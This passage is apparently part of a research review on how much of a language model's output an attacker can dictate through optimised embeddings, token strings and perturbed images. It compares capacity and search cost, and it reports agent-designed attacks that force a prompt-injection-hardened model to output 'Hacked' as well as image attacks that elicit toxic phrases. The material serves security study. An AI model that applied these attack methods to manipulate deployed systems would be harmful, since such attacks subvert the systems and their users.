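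Dividing the nominal bits of a vector by the surprisal it removed gives a resistance equivalent to Fort's. For Llama-3.1-8B on random words, this is 65,536 / 4,541, or about 14 input bits per output bit. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, with Fort's values where they exist.

| Model | Nominal bits in one vector | Surprisal removed, random words (bits) | Input bits per output bit | χ from the half-correct test |
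|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 501 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 630 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 | 1,108 | 29.6 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 40,960 | 1,026 | 39.9 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | 2,265 | 14.5 | not measured |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49,152 | 3,383 | 14.5 | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 | 4,541 | 14.4 | not measured |

Two quite different experiments give similar results for the same Pythia models when only correct tokens are counted. Fort calculates χ as if all the tokens at t_max were controlled, although only half are correct, and the resulting values differ from those of Kuratov and colleagues by up to a factor of 1.8. Counting only the correct tokens doubles χ to about 43, 30, 33 and 50 for the four models, and the values from Kuratov and colleagues are equal to these or somewhat lower.

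The results for the three Llama models agree closely, which supports κ growing with width better than Fort's own table does. The match to the first decimal is luck, because the surprisal removed varies by about 20% from text to text. The agreement also depends on using the right width for Llama-3.2-3B. Kuratov and colleagues list it as 4,096 and conclude that the 8B model uses its embeddings more fully than the 3B model. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) gives 3,072, the width of the model Meta released. With this figure, the difference between the two models disappears on random text.

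More vectors give almost proportionally more control, as Fort's law predicts. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for one vector alone. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, which filled the rest of its context window. One vector also controlled 512 tokens in Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

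### How much depends on the search

In these figures, a vector controls about twice as much text in Llama-3.2-1B as in Pythia-1.4B, although both models have the same width. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to better training of the newer models, but much of this difference comes from how the vector was searched for. Tarasov and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set how far the optimiser moves at each step. On the same ten book texts, one vector in Pythia-1.4B controlled 188 tokens at Kuratov and colleagues' rate of 0.01 and 544 at a rate of 0.5.

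On a larger set of 50 books, the faster rate removed 1,639 bits of surprisal from Pythia-1.4B, about twice the 793 that Kuratov and colleagues had found on the same kind of text. This lowers Pythia's measured resistance from 41 to 20, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changes, from about 13 in the earlier study to 15 in the later one. Pythia was therefore only a little harder to control than Llama, and the first search had missed most of the available control over it. With a modified objective and five times as many steps, Tarasov and colleagues later reached 768 tokens in Pythia-1.4B. Fort's multipliers are probably too low too, because his searches stopped after 300 steps at a single learning rate.

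Sastre and Rosá discovered the effect independently. They searched for one vector for each of 60 passages in English or Spanish, with an average length of up to about 240 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all of them. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced only one of the 20 long English passages, although Kuratov and colleagues had made it reproduce texts twice as long. The searches on these 20 passages averaged 2,988 of the 3,000 permitted steps, so most of them stopped at the limit. On the 8B model, a search for a 1,000-character passage took about 700 steps, or two minutes on one data-centre processor. The model also reproduced hurtful tweets word for word, which led Sastre and Rosá to warn that attackers could use such vectors.

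### Exact control in free generation

A text can pass the 99% threshold and still fail almost completely in free generation, because the threshold is measured with teacher forcing. Tarasov and colleagues ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B until teacher-forced accuracy reached 99.96%, but the model still reproduced only 40% of the text on average in free generation. The spread around this average is almost as wide as it can be, so the model must have reproduced some texts nearly in full and gone wrong at the start of others.

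The progressive method produces vectors that get every token right, so in principle they must also work in free generation. For Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors encoded 1,438 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 380. But when run with ordinary software, the model reproduced only 68.5% of the target.

The cause is rounding. The search stops as soon as the correct token scores higher than any other, even by a tiny margin. The software that computes attention adds numbers in an order that depends on the sequence length, which is fixed during the search but grows during generation. This changes the last digits of the scores, so another token may overtake the correct one, and the text then diverges from the target.

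An attacker can guard against this by requiring a larger lead. When Tarasov and colleagues required a lead of 2 in the model's raw scores, the average length fell to 1,251 tokens, and free generation reproduced 97% of the text. A lead of 1, with extra weight on the tokens that had not yet reached it, reproduced 700 tokens perfectly. An attacker can dictate the full 1,438 tokens only if the search uses the same arithmetic as the target system. Otherwise, an attacker can realistically dictate 700 to 1,250 tokens per vector word for word, or one to two pages of text.

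A vector that forces a model to output a text does not act as a substitute for that text, and it interferes with the model's ability to use the text for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues made vectors for the opening passages in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, and placed each vector before its original passage. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41%, even though the model still had the full passage.

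### Why 256 numbers are not enough

The gain that Tarasov and colleagues got from restricting the search to 256 dimensions is easy to misread. Instead of adjusting all 4,096 numbers of a vector e separately, they wrote it as

e = Wz + b,

where z is a list of 256 numbers, W is a matrix that turns it into 4,096 numbers, and b is a fixed offset. With this restriction, one vector controlled 1,697 tokens on average in Llama-3.1-8B, up from 1,438. An attacker might seem to need only 256 numbers.

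The 256 numbers can't hold all the information needed to produce the text. At 16 bits each, they hold 4,096 bits, but the vectors removed 4,814 bits of surprisal on average. The rest of the information is in W and b, which together contain over a million numbers and which the search also fits to each text. The attacker still has to supply all 4,096 coordinates of e. The restriction only changes how the optimiser searches for them, and apparently it improves the search.

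Tarasov and colleagues tested how much output z can control alone, using SmolLM2-1.7B. They first fitted a shared W and b to 50 texts, with a separate z for each text, and controlled 742 tokens per text. When they froze W and b and fitted only z to 50 new texts, control fell to 8.7 tokens, or 36 bits.

Fort's law for partial embeddings gives a similar figure. In Pythia-1.4B, which has the same width as SmolLM2-1.7B, controlling 256 of the 2,048 coordinates should give a t_max of 16, with about eight tokens correct. The models, texts and scoring differ, so the match is partly chance. Still, both experiments suggest that 256 truly free numbers can control around ten tokens, not 1,700.

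### Depth, width and training

Tarasov and colleagues also tested what limits the amount of text a vector can carry. They kept only the first few layers of several models, briefly retrained the shortened models, and repeated the measurement. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector controlled 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four, and 1,438 with all 32. In Qwen3-8B, it controlled 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the count instead fell from 455 tokens with eight layers to 335 with all 24, perhaps because only the shortened versions had been retrained.

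Width had an even larger effect. The researchers cut three SmolLM2 models, with embeddings of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers, down to eight layers each. One vector controlled 42, 85 and 429 tokens respectively. A model 3.6 times as wide gave the attacker ten times as many tokens, a steeper increase than Fort's formula predicts for constant χ. The three models were trained separately before the cut, so width may not account for the whole increase.

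A vector can dictate a good deal of text through transformer layers that have never been trained, as long as the attacker can tailor it to those layers and the output matrix, which turns vectors into scores for each token, is intact. In the trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a vector could dictate 335 tokens. When researchers replaced all the transformer layers with random ones, it could still dictate 148. Replacing only the output matrix reduced the number from 335 to 33.

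An attacker who can write to the activations of every layer, not only to the embeddings, can dictate more tokens. With a separate vector at each of its 16 layers, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens under teacher forcing, about ten times as many as with one embedding. That is 256 tokens per vector, fewer than the roughly 400 for a single embedding. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 8,192 tokens this way, and the researchers ran out of memory before they found its limit.

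### Whole texts in a single pass

In all of these attacks, the model reads its own earlier output as it goes along, which helps it to continue. Mezentsev and Oseledets removed this help. They chose two vectors, e and m, and gave the model the input

e, m, m, …, m

with one position for each target token. They then read off the top-ranked token at every position after a single run of the model. Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of book text or 512 tokens of random words at 99% accuracy. For Llama-3.2-1B the limits were 362 and 256, compared with 512 and 316 when Kuratov and colleagues generated token by token from one vector. Reading back its own output thus gave the model some extra length, but most of the control was there without it.

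Here 99% accuracy means that 99% of the text is correct, since errors can't affect later positions. Ordinary chat software generates one token at a time and would not use the other predictions, so the method isn't a practical attack on it.

The attacker needs two different vectors. With one vector repeated at every position, average accuracy on two-token texts was only 45%, because Llama models use position only to decide how much each vector attends to the others. If all the vectors are identical, every weighted average of them is identical too, and the model must predict the same token at every position. If the first vector is different, the averages can differ between positions, and so can the predicted tokens.

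The experiment also shows that κ can understate an attack's strength, because it counts input positions rather than the numbers the attacker is free to choose. The attacker has to fill every position here, so κ is at most one output token per position, far below the 128 that Fort found for Pythia-1.4B. Yet the attacker chooses only two vectors, or 8,192 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, however long the text is.

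Much of the second vector can be prepared in advance. Mezentsev and Oseledets reproduced 256 texts almost perfectly with one shared m, keeping the best of ten attempts for each text. However, sharing m made the search less reliable, and in the main experiments it halved the length of text that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce.

In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) added noise to the other vector, e, in Llama-3.2-1B to test how precisely an attacker must place it. The noise ranged from 5% to 100% of the vector's length. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, and it fell similarly for four kinds of noise.

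Longer texts require more precise embeddings. Tarasov and colleagues found embeddings that made models generate chosen texts token by token, then measured the area of a flat slice of embedding space around each one in which at least 90% of the tokens stayed correct. In four models, this area was about a hundred times smaller for the longest texts a vector could encode than for the shortest. An attacker who can only set an embedding approximately, for example by altering a picture, can therefore probably dictate much less text than one who can set its values directly.

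## Is text a weaker channel, or only a harder one to search?

Most attackers can write text but cannot set embeddings. To find out how much control they lose, Fort ran a second experiment on Pythia-70M that replaced input tokens instead of altering embeddings. The input was 40 random tokens, and the target was a continuation of one, two or four other random tokens. The search went through the first positions of the input in order and, at each one, kept the token from the vocabulary that made the target most probable.

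As with embeddings, Fort looked for the point where half of the target tokens were correct. This took 11.7 replacements for one target token, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four, or 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120 output tokens per input token. Fort averages these to 0.12, so an attacker needs about eight input tokens for each output token. Input and output tokens come from the same vocabulary and hold the same number of bits, so the attack resistance χ is also about eight (Fort gives 8.3). For embeddings of the same model, the attack multiplier κ was 24.2 and χ was 21.7.

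One embedding thus controls about 200 times as much output as one text token. But it also has 525 times as many nominal bits, so text controls about 2.6 times as much output per nominal bit. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model learned to predict tokens from other tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors. The two ratios, 200 and 525, would be equal if the number of free choices fully explained an attacker's power. Fort considers them close enough, given how simple the theory is, to support the dimension-mismatch hypothesis.

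### Weak points of the comparison

The measurement covers one small model and at most four target tokens. With four, the attack replaced 33 of the 40 input tokens, which left little room for longer targets. Fort also weighted the three estimates by the squares of their errors, so the least precise ones counted most in the average. The usual method gives precise estimates more weight and would yield an average of about 0.093, or 11 input tokens per output token.

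Better searches could lower the resistance of both tokens and embeddings. The token search never returns to a position once it has chosen a token there, so it can miss tokens that work only in combination. If a higher learning rate helped as much in Pythia-70M as it later did in Pythia-1.4B, the resistance of embeddings would fall from 21.7 to about 11.

The comparison also counts all 16 bits of every coordinate. If the model responds to only p of them, the resistance of embeddings is really 21.7 × p/16. This equals the 8.3 for text when

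p = 16 × 8.3 / 21.7 ≈ 6.1.

If the model used about six bits of each embedding coordinate, a bit of text and a bit of an embedding would give an attacker equal control, and if it used fewer, a bit of the embedding would give more. Fort did not measure how many bits the model uses, but one could find out by rounding the attacker's vector to fewer and fewer bits until control begins to drop. Without that measurement, there is no good evidence that text gives more control per bit.

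Text is a weaker channel than embeddings at each input position. This gap doesn't depend on precision, and no search can close it completely. One input token can determine at most one random output token, while one embedding of Pythia-70M gets about 12 right. Better searches can only bring text attacks closer to their limit. The gap is wider in larger models. Kuratov and colleagues found that a single embedding of Llama-3.1-8B supplied 267 times as many bits of random words as one token from that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries can hold.

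### Likely targets and random ones

Bhargava and colleagues tested larger models, using prompts of up to ten tokens. They put each prompt before a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tried to make a chosen token the model's top prediction for the next token. When they chose the token that came next in the article, they succeeded for more than 97% of 5,000 passages with Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. When they chose from the model's 75 most likely next tokens, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. But when they chose at random from Falcon-7B's whole vocabulary, they succeeded only 46% of the time.

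A natural target has low surprisal, so many prompts will produce it. Most of the vocabulary makes no sense after a given passage, so a random target usually has far higher surprisal. The 97% figure measures how easily a prompt can steer a model among plausible continuations, and provides little evidence about exact control.

Only the result for random targets is comparable with Fort's. Ten tokens forced one random token 46% of the time in Falcon-7B. In Fort's study, 11.7 tokens did so half the time in Pythia-70M, which has a hundredth as many parameters. This agreement suggests that Fort's figure is not peculiar to a tiny model. However, both studies used search methods from 2023, so both results could reflect the same weaknesses in those methods.

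An attacker can elicit outputs even when the model gives them a low probability. Some of the tokens that Falcon-7B ranked as least likely became its top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the random targets that Bhargava and colleagues could reach, a token's rank was almost unrelated to the length of prompt needed. With embeddings, by contrast, tokens with higher surprisal took more optimisation steps.

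A very short prompt is enough to make a model produce some long texts. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text exactly. They began by optimising five random tokens, then removed one token after each success and added five after each failure. Two optimised tokens added to the request "Give me a famous quote" made the chat version of Llama-2-7B produce one particular 16-word quotation. The model had memorised the quotation, so the two tokens only had to select it from the others it had memorised. The search found no such short prompts for texts that appeared online after the model's training.

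Models that follow instructions can also come close to the limit for arbitrary text. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a model that is good at repeating will output any string it is told to repeat. The prompt then consists of the target and a short instruction, so a long target takes barely more than one input token per output token and requires no search. Pythia-70M has not learned to follow instructions, so Fort's ratio of eight to one probably understates what text can do to a chat model. Attackers of chat models need optimised strings mainly when the model would refuse a plain instruction, or when its developers have trained it to ignore instructions in the part of the input the attacker controls.

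### Inputs that exist and inputs that a search can find

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a way to check whether a search fails because the model is robust or because the search is poor. They first ran two token searches of the time, ARCA and GBDA, which could each change 30 tokens of a conversation to make the model output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Against Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid such language, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%, which was consistent with either explanation.

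Carlini and colleagues then built test problems known to have solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, tried up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. They chose as the target an output that appeared about once in a million attempts, so brute force had already found a solution to every problem. ARCA solved only 11% of the problems and GBDA 3%. When the searches could change ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 31% and GBDA just under 10%.

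These failures show that the searches were too weak to reveal whether Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues picked each target after seeing what GPT-2 could produce, so their results don't show that text can force every output an attacker might want.

Attacks through images, by contrast, made LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4 produce the toxic phrases in every trial. The researchers started from an image of random noise and followed the gradient for at most 500 steps. They set no effective limit on how much the image could change, but small changes were enough. Mini GPT-4 is the most informative case because its designers connected an image encoder to Vicuna without altering Vicuna itself, and more than 90% of the text attacks on Vicuna had failed.

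Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text searches would succeed too. Image attacks had already found input vectors that make the language model produce the harmful phrases, and the known text searches were missing solutions that existed. The conjecture is reasonable, but this evidence doesn't prove it, because an image can produce vectors that don't match any token.

For an attacker who can set every embedding, a proof does exist. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, start from the form that the layers of most modern transformers share,

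g(x) = f(N(x)) + x,

where N rescales the input so that its length stays bounded and f is the main computation. To obtain an output y, the attacker needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(N(x)). Since N(x) is bounded, the right-hand side never moves further than a fixed distance from y, however large x is. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a suitable x exists. Repeating the argument for each layer extends it to the whole transformer.

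Jiang and Haghtalab used this to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was trained. They chose a vector for every position and read the sentence from the final layer. This differs from making a model generate a long text from one vector. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply directly to prompts made of tokens.

Prompts can produce almost none of the activations that vectors can, because there are finitely many prompts of a given length but a continuum of possible activations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) apply this to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activations of a steered model. Even if someone chooses the added vector so that the activations match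 those of another prompt at one position, the activations will differ at the next. The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three open models, using two methods, and found none.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that success at steering a model is not evidence that a text attack could do the same. This is a fair warning, but the theorem does not rule out a text attack either, because it is only about whether a prompt can reproduce the steered internal states exactly. Changing the last digit of one activation would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, usually without altering a word of the output. A prompt only has to reach one of the many states that lead to the same text.

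Bhargava and colleagues proved that some outputs are unreachable, but only for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average with contributions from the attacker's k tokens and the fixed text. The attacker's contribution has a length of at most kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest embedding allowed. If the fixed text's contribution has a component perpendicular to the desired output that is longer than kγ, no choice of attacker tokens can cancel it. The bound grows with k, so longer prompts can reach more outputs. Because the result applies to exact output vectors of one layer, it is hard to use it to identify sentences that a full model can never produce.

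### Better searches for text

Carlini and colleagues' conjecture held up within the same year, when Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and used it to make safety-trained models produce objectionable text. GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements that should make the target text more likely, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. It repeats this many times and, unlike Fort's search, can revisit any position.

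Researchers have since published dozens of variants, and AI agents have now improved on them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents mostly running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with 33 published methods, then wrote, tested and revised new search programs over 100 experiments. Each attack had to make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens by controlling 15 input tokens. The input contained no other text apart from the chat format, and each attack could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

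The study reports the average loss per target token. The table converts this to e^(−loss), the typical probability that each model assigned to a target token when the earlier ones were correct. The last column shows the better result from the two agent-designed methods with the lowest average loss.

| Model | GCG | Best published method, some with tuned settings | Agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
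| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.05% | 11% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 13% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 76% | 51% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.6% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.6% | 5% | 1.5% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the agents' methods nearly forced ten random tokens with fifteen input tokens, a ratio of 1.5 to one compared with Fort's eight to one. Under greedy decoding, the model always chooses a token with a probability above one half. But these figures are averages, which can hide a single failed token, so they do not show that all ten tokens always came out right.

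The agents made no progress on Llama-2-7B, although they developed their methods partly on that model. Here, too, the cause is more likely the search than the capacity of text. *Claudini* notes that the input is longer than the target, so an instruction to repeat the target should solve the task. Only one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used this. Within eight attempts it began placing the target in the starting input, and on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B it reached a typical probability of 96%. The researchers excluded this result from their main comparison because they wanted better search methods. It is the study's most informative result about the capacity of text, because all 33 published methods had missed a solution that a person could write down.

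The agents mainly combined parts of existing methods. Their best designs built on ADC, a method that treats each position as an adjustable mixture of tokens and gradually narrows that mixture to a single token. This gives a text attacker some of the advantages of continuous search, but the final input must still consist of real tokens.

The methods that were good at forcing random tokens also worked in a practical attack. The researchers used them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. With 20 tokens hidden in such data, the best agent-designed methods made the model output the word "Hacked" in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. The attacker had white-box access to the model.

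### What the search costs

How often a text attack succeeds depends heavily on how long the search runs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia and Qwen2.5 models that had been turned into classifiers, which sorted texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate e-mail. They used GCG to add ten tokens to each text and try to reverse the answer. For models of all sizes, the success rate rose smoothly with the compute used for the attack. The same happened with other attack methods and with models trained to resist attacks.

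Picking one of two answers takes only one bit, and ten tokens hold more than 150 bits. So in many of the failed attacks, some ten-token string would probably have fooled the classifier, but the search stopped before finding it. A success rate measured at a single search budget depends on that budget as much as on the model.

Larger models take more computation to attack because each run takes more operations. But without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, some larger models were easier to fool than smaller ones.

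Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on successful attacks, more reliably increased the compute an attack needed. Before this training, an attack on the Pythia spam classifiers succeeded half of the time with a millionth of the compute used in the model's original training. After a small amount of adversarial training, attacks using the same compute succeeded less than 10% of the time. But at every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues expect that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues.

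Howe and colleagues also note that methods which alter a model's internal vectors find successful attacks with less compute than GCG, but they give no figure. Fort's two experiments on Pythia-70M allow a rough estimate. To choose 12 input tokens, the text search ran the model about 600,000 times, and it forced one output token in half of the trials, which works out to 1.2 million runs per correct token. The embedding attack took 300 steps, each using about as much compute as three runs, and got about 12 tokens right, or one for every 75 runs. By this measure, the embedding attack needed about 16,000 times less compute per correct token than the text search.

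The newest token searches have closed most of this gap. In Llama-3-8B, the agents' methods used 10¹⁷ operations to try to force ten random tokens, or about 170 bits. Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps to find one embedding that made Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, reproduce 792 tokens of random words. At about six operations per parameter per token in each step, that search took at most 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and supplied 4,541 bits. The embedding attack therefore needed about one-sixteenth as many operations per bit of output. Its real advantage is probably larger, since the text attack did not force every token and the embedding search may have finished early.

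## How much of the output can an altered image dictate?

Carlini and colleagues used altered images to make models output toxic phrases of up to three tokens. Later researchers tried whole sentences and lists of random words. Their results give a first idea of how many of an image's nominal bits an attacker can use.

### From pixels to vectors

The software first resizes the picture. A 1,920×1,080 photograph has about 6.2 million colour values, and shrinking it to the 336×336 pixels that LLaVA-1.5 uses leaves 338,688, about one-eighteenth as many. The attacker therefore gains little from the extra pixels of a large photograph.

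The encoder then cuts the picture into square patches, which together still contain every colour value. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 patches with 588 values each. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and its attention layers mix information between patches, so a change in one corner can affect the vectors for the whole picture. This step loses information, because the encoder responds strongly to some differences between pictures and hardly at all to others. The projection matrix then converts each vector to the length the language model uses, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7B version.

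The language model thus receives about 2.36 million numbers, seven times as many as the pixel values the attacker can set, so the attacker cannot choose them all independently. Small changes to the pixels can move the vectors in at most 338,688 independent directions, and the budget limits how far the vectors move.

Models that compress the vectors lose more information about the picture. DeepSeek-OCR, an open model for reading documents, represents a 1,024×1,024 picture with 256 vectors, or one for every 12,288 colour values, so a huge number of different pictures must produce nearly the same vectors.

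### Forcing one sentence

Bailey and colleagues tested whether a picture could make the model output an exact nine-word sentence. They optimised each picture over a large set of user instructions and then tested it with 1,000 new ones. Each picture was 224 by 224 pixels and so had 150,528 colour values. The table adds the nominal bits for each constraint. The last column shows a harder target, the e-mail command, which required the model to copy in the user's words.

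| What the attacker may change | Nominal bits | Fixed sentence | E-mail command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value, by up to 2/255 | 350,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Every value, by up to 4/255 | 477,000 | 94% | 80% |
| Every value, by up to 8/255 | 615,000 | 99% | 73% |
| Every value, by up to 16/255 | 759,000 | 99% | 90% |
| Every value, by up to 32/255 | 907,000 | 100% | 96% |
| A 40-pixel square, freely | 38,400 | 0% | 0% |
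| A 60-pixel square, freely | 86,400 | 95% | 4% |
| A 80-pixel square, freely | 153,600 | 100% | 79% |
| A 100-pixel square, freely | 240,000 | 100% | 92% |

Nominal bits do not predict which attacks work. The 60-pixel square covers 7% of the picture and forced the sentence 95% of the time. Changes of up to 2/255 across the whole picture have four times as many nominal bits but never worked. The square works better because each of its values can change across the full range, not just by up to two steps. An attacker who cannot control where the square appears needs a much larger one. When the position varied at random, a 120-pixel square always failed and a 160-pixel square, about half of the picture, succeeded 98% of the time.

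For comparison, Bailey and colleagues optimised 32 text tokens with GCG. These tokens made the model output exactly the sentence only 13.5% of the time. Most replies contained the sentence but continued with extra text, so the score understates how well the tokens worked. They chose 32 tokens because they counted 32 vectors per picture, but their encoder cuts a 224-pixel picture into 256 patches, so the image attack probably had more input positions than the text attack.

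The jump in success between 2/255 and 4/255 could reflect the model's robustness or a weak search. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) studied this range with an attack that makes the model perceive a different scene. The attack alters a source picture until its vector at each position points in nearly the same direction as the target picture's. Bailey and colleagues had tried to match the vectors of a text prompt in a similar way and failed. Matching another picture should be easier, because the encoder can certainly produce that picture's vectors.

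Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Qwen3-VL named the target's main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source's object was. On 469 pairs of photographs, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. The model confirmed the target's object more often, in 35% of cases at 2/255 and 81% at 4/255. Some replies mixed the two scenes, such as a cat from the target lying on stone steps from the source. When an attack instead optimized the picture to make the model name the target, its success rate levelled off at about 24%, largely because the model also reported the source's object.

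For short videos, the vector-matching attack succeeded 35.9% of the time at 1/255. At 2/255, success varied by less than 8% when Zhang and colleagues sampled between 0.5 and 4 frames per second, so the attack's success does not seem to be due to a video containing many more colour values than a photograph. The results show that very faint changes can control what a model detects in its input, but not that they can dictate its wording.

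### Longer and less predictable targets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked four models in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, using combinations of ten pictures, ten target sentences and five prompts. The average success rate was about 90%. The study used perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 but did not break this average down by budget. GPT-4o judged whether the attack had steered the reply toward the target, so a reply that only came close to the target could count as a success.

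Another of their tests used random token sequences as targets, on 874 paintings by Van Gogh. Success ranged from 78% to 90% across the four models at 4/255, and from 93% to 99% at 16/255. The test was meant to stop models from describing the paintings, and any irrelevant reply counted as a success, so these figures are not evidence of exact control over random text.

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested the 2025 method and required the reply to match the target character for character. The five targets had between 1 and 17 words, and the budget was 16/255. On one collection of pictures, the older method succeeded 86% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. On another, it succeeded only 31% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL and 45% with InternVL-2.5. An attacker can therefore dictate short sentences exactly, but how reliably depends on the model and the pictures.

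How much of the output an altered image can dictate also depends on the user's question. When the question was unrelated to the one used in the optimisation, the older method succeeded less than 9% of the time. *Attention Hijacking* raised this to between 65% and 96% on the first collection. Its method adds a second goal to the optimisation, which is to make the model pay more attention to the picture than to the question while it writes the target.

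Smaller budgets worked almost as well on an easy target. The new method made InternVL-2.5 give a one-sentence refusal 92% of the time at 4/255 and every time at 16/255. Chat models often produce such refusals without any attack, so the target probably has low surprisal.

The same study's best test of capacity used random lists of 20 to 100 everyday words. With the original question, InternVL-2.5 reproduced lists of up to 60 words more than 90% of the time. The success rate fell for longer lists, although some attacks still worked at 100 words.

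A word chosen at random from 1,000 everyday words carries about 10 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,304 carries 15.6. Sixty random words therefore carry roughly 600 to 940 bits. A 336×336 picture with a budget of 8/255 has 1.38 million nominal bits, 1,500 to 2,300 times as many. The budget in this test was twice as large, so the gap was even wider. A single free embedding of Llama-3.1-8B dictated about 4,500 bits of random words. The picture therefore dictated less than one embedding can, although it fills hundreds of input positions.

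A better search would probably narrow this gap. The image attack ran for 300 steps, whereas Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 for an embedding, and the lists stopped at 100 words. But the picture could also have fewer than 600 usable bits. The study prints only one list of 100 words, and forcing that list does not prove that the attack could force any other list of the same length. It would have to do so to show that the picture has 600 usable bits or more.

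Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that images give attackers more control than text. They derive how far each input can change before the output may change, and find a smaller distance for images. However, they measure the image distance in pixel values and the text distance in word embeddings after synonym substitutions, so the two have no common unit. An attacker who writes text is also not limited to synonyms.

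### One perturbation, several outputs

In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took on a harder task, using one perturbation to trigger a different output for each kind of scene. They had in mind systems that treat every camera frame as a new input, such as some driving and robot models. An attacker might want such a system to accelerate in one situation and merge in another. Fort's multi-attacks on classifiers also gave many pictures their own labels, but they only had to work on the pictures used to build them, whereas Li and colleagues tested their perturbations on new pictures.

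The attacker could freely change either a border six pixels wide (7,056 pixels) or four 20-by-20-pixel squares in the corners (1,600 pixels). Both changes are easy to see. The attacker had white-box access to the model, and a reply counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly.

With a border and one-word targets, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right output 93% of the time for two kinds of scene, 77% for three, 61% for four, 66% for five and 31% for nine. The rise from four to five is probably noise, since there were only about 20 test pictures for each kind of scene.

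Li and colleagues also varied the length of the targets. Averaged over LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with two 10-word targets but only 54% with five 4-word targets. Both cases have 20 words, so total word count doesn't explain the difference. With one-word targets, the average was about 95% for two scenes and 70% for five. Lengthening two targets from one word to ten therefore lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points, while going from two scenes to five lowered it by 25.

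One likely reason is that the targets were meaningful sentences, in which the early words make the later ones more predictable. Li and colleagues suggest that once the model has begun with the wrong words, the rest becomes easier to control. Random words would give the attacker less of this help. With two targets, even 15-word sentences worked 78% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 83% on InternVL3.

The study's closest result to a capacity curve comes from varying the size of the altered region. The table lists success rates for eight one-word targets on new pictures, ordered by the number of pixels the attacker could change.

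| Region | Free pixels | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 20-pixel corners | 1,600 | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Four 30-pixel corners | 3,600 | 37% | 33% | 54% |
| Border 4 pixels wide | 4,736 | 22% | 16% | 29% |
| Four 40-pixel corners | 6,400 | 51% | 58% | 69% |
| Border 6 pixels wide | 7,056 | 41% | 26% | 61% |
| Border 8 pixels wide | 9,344 | 56% | 43% | 59% |

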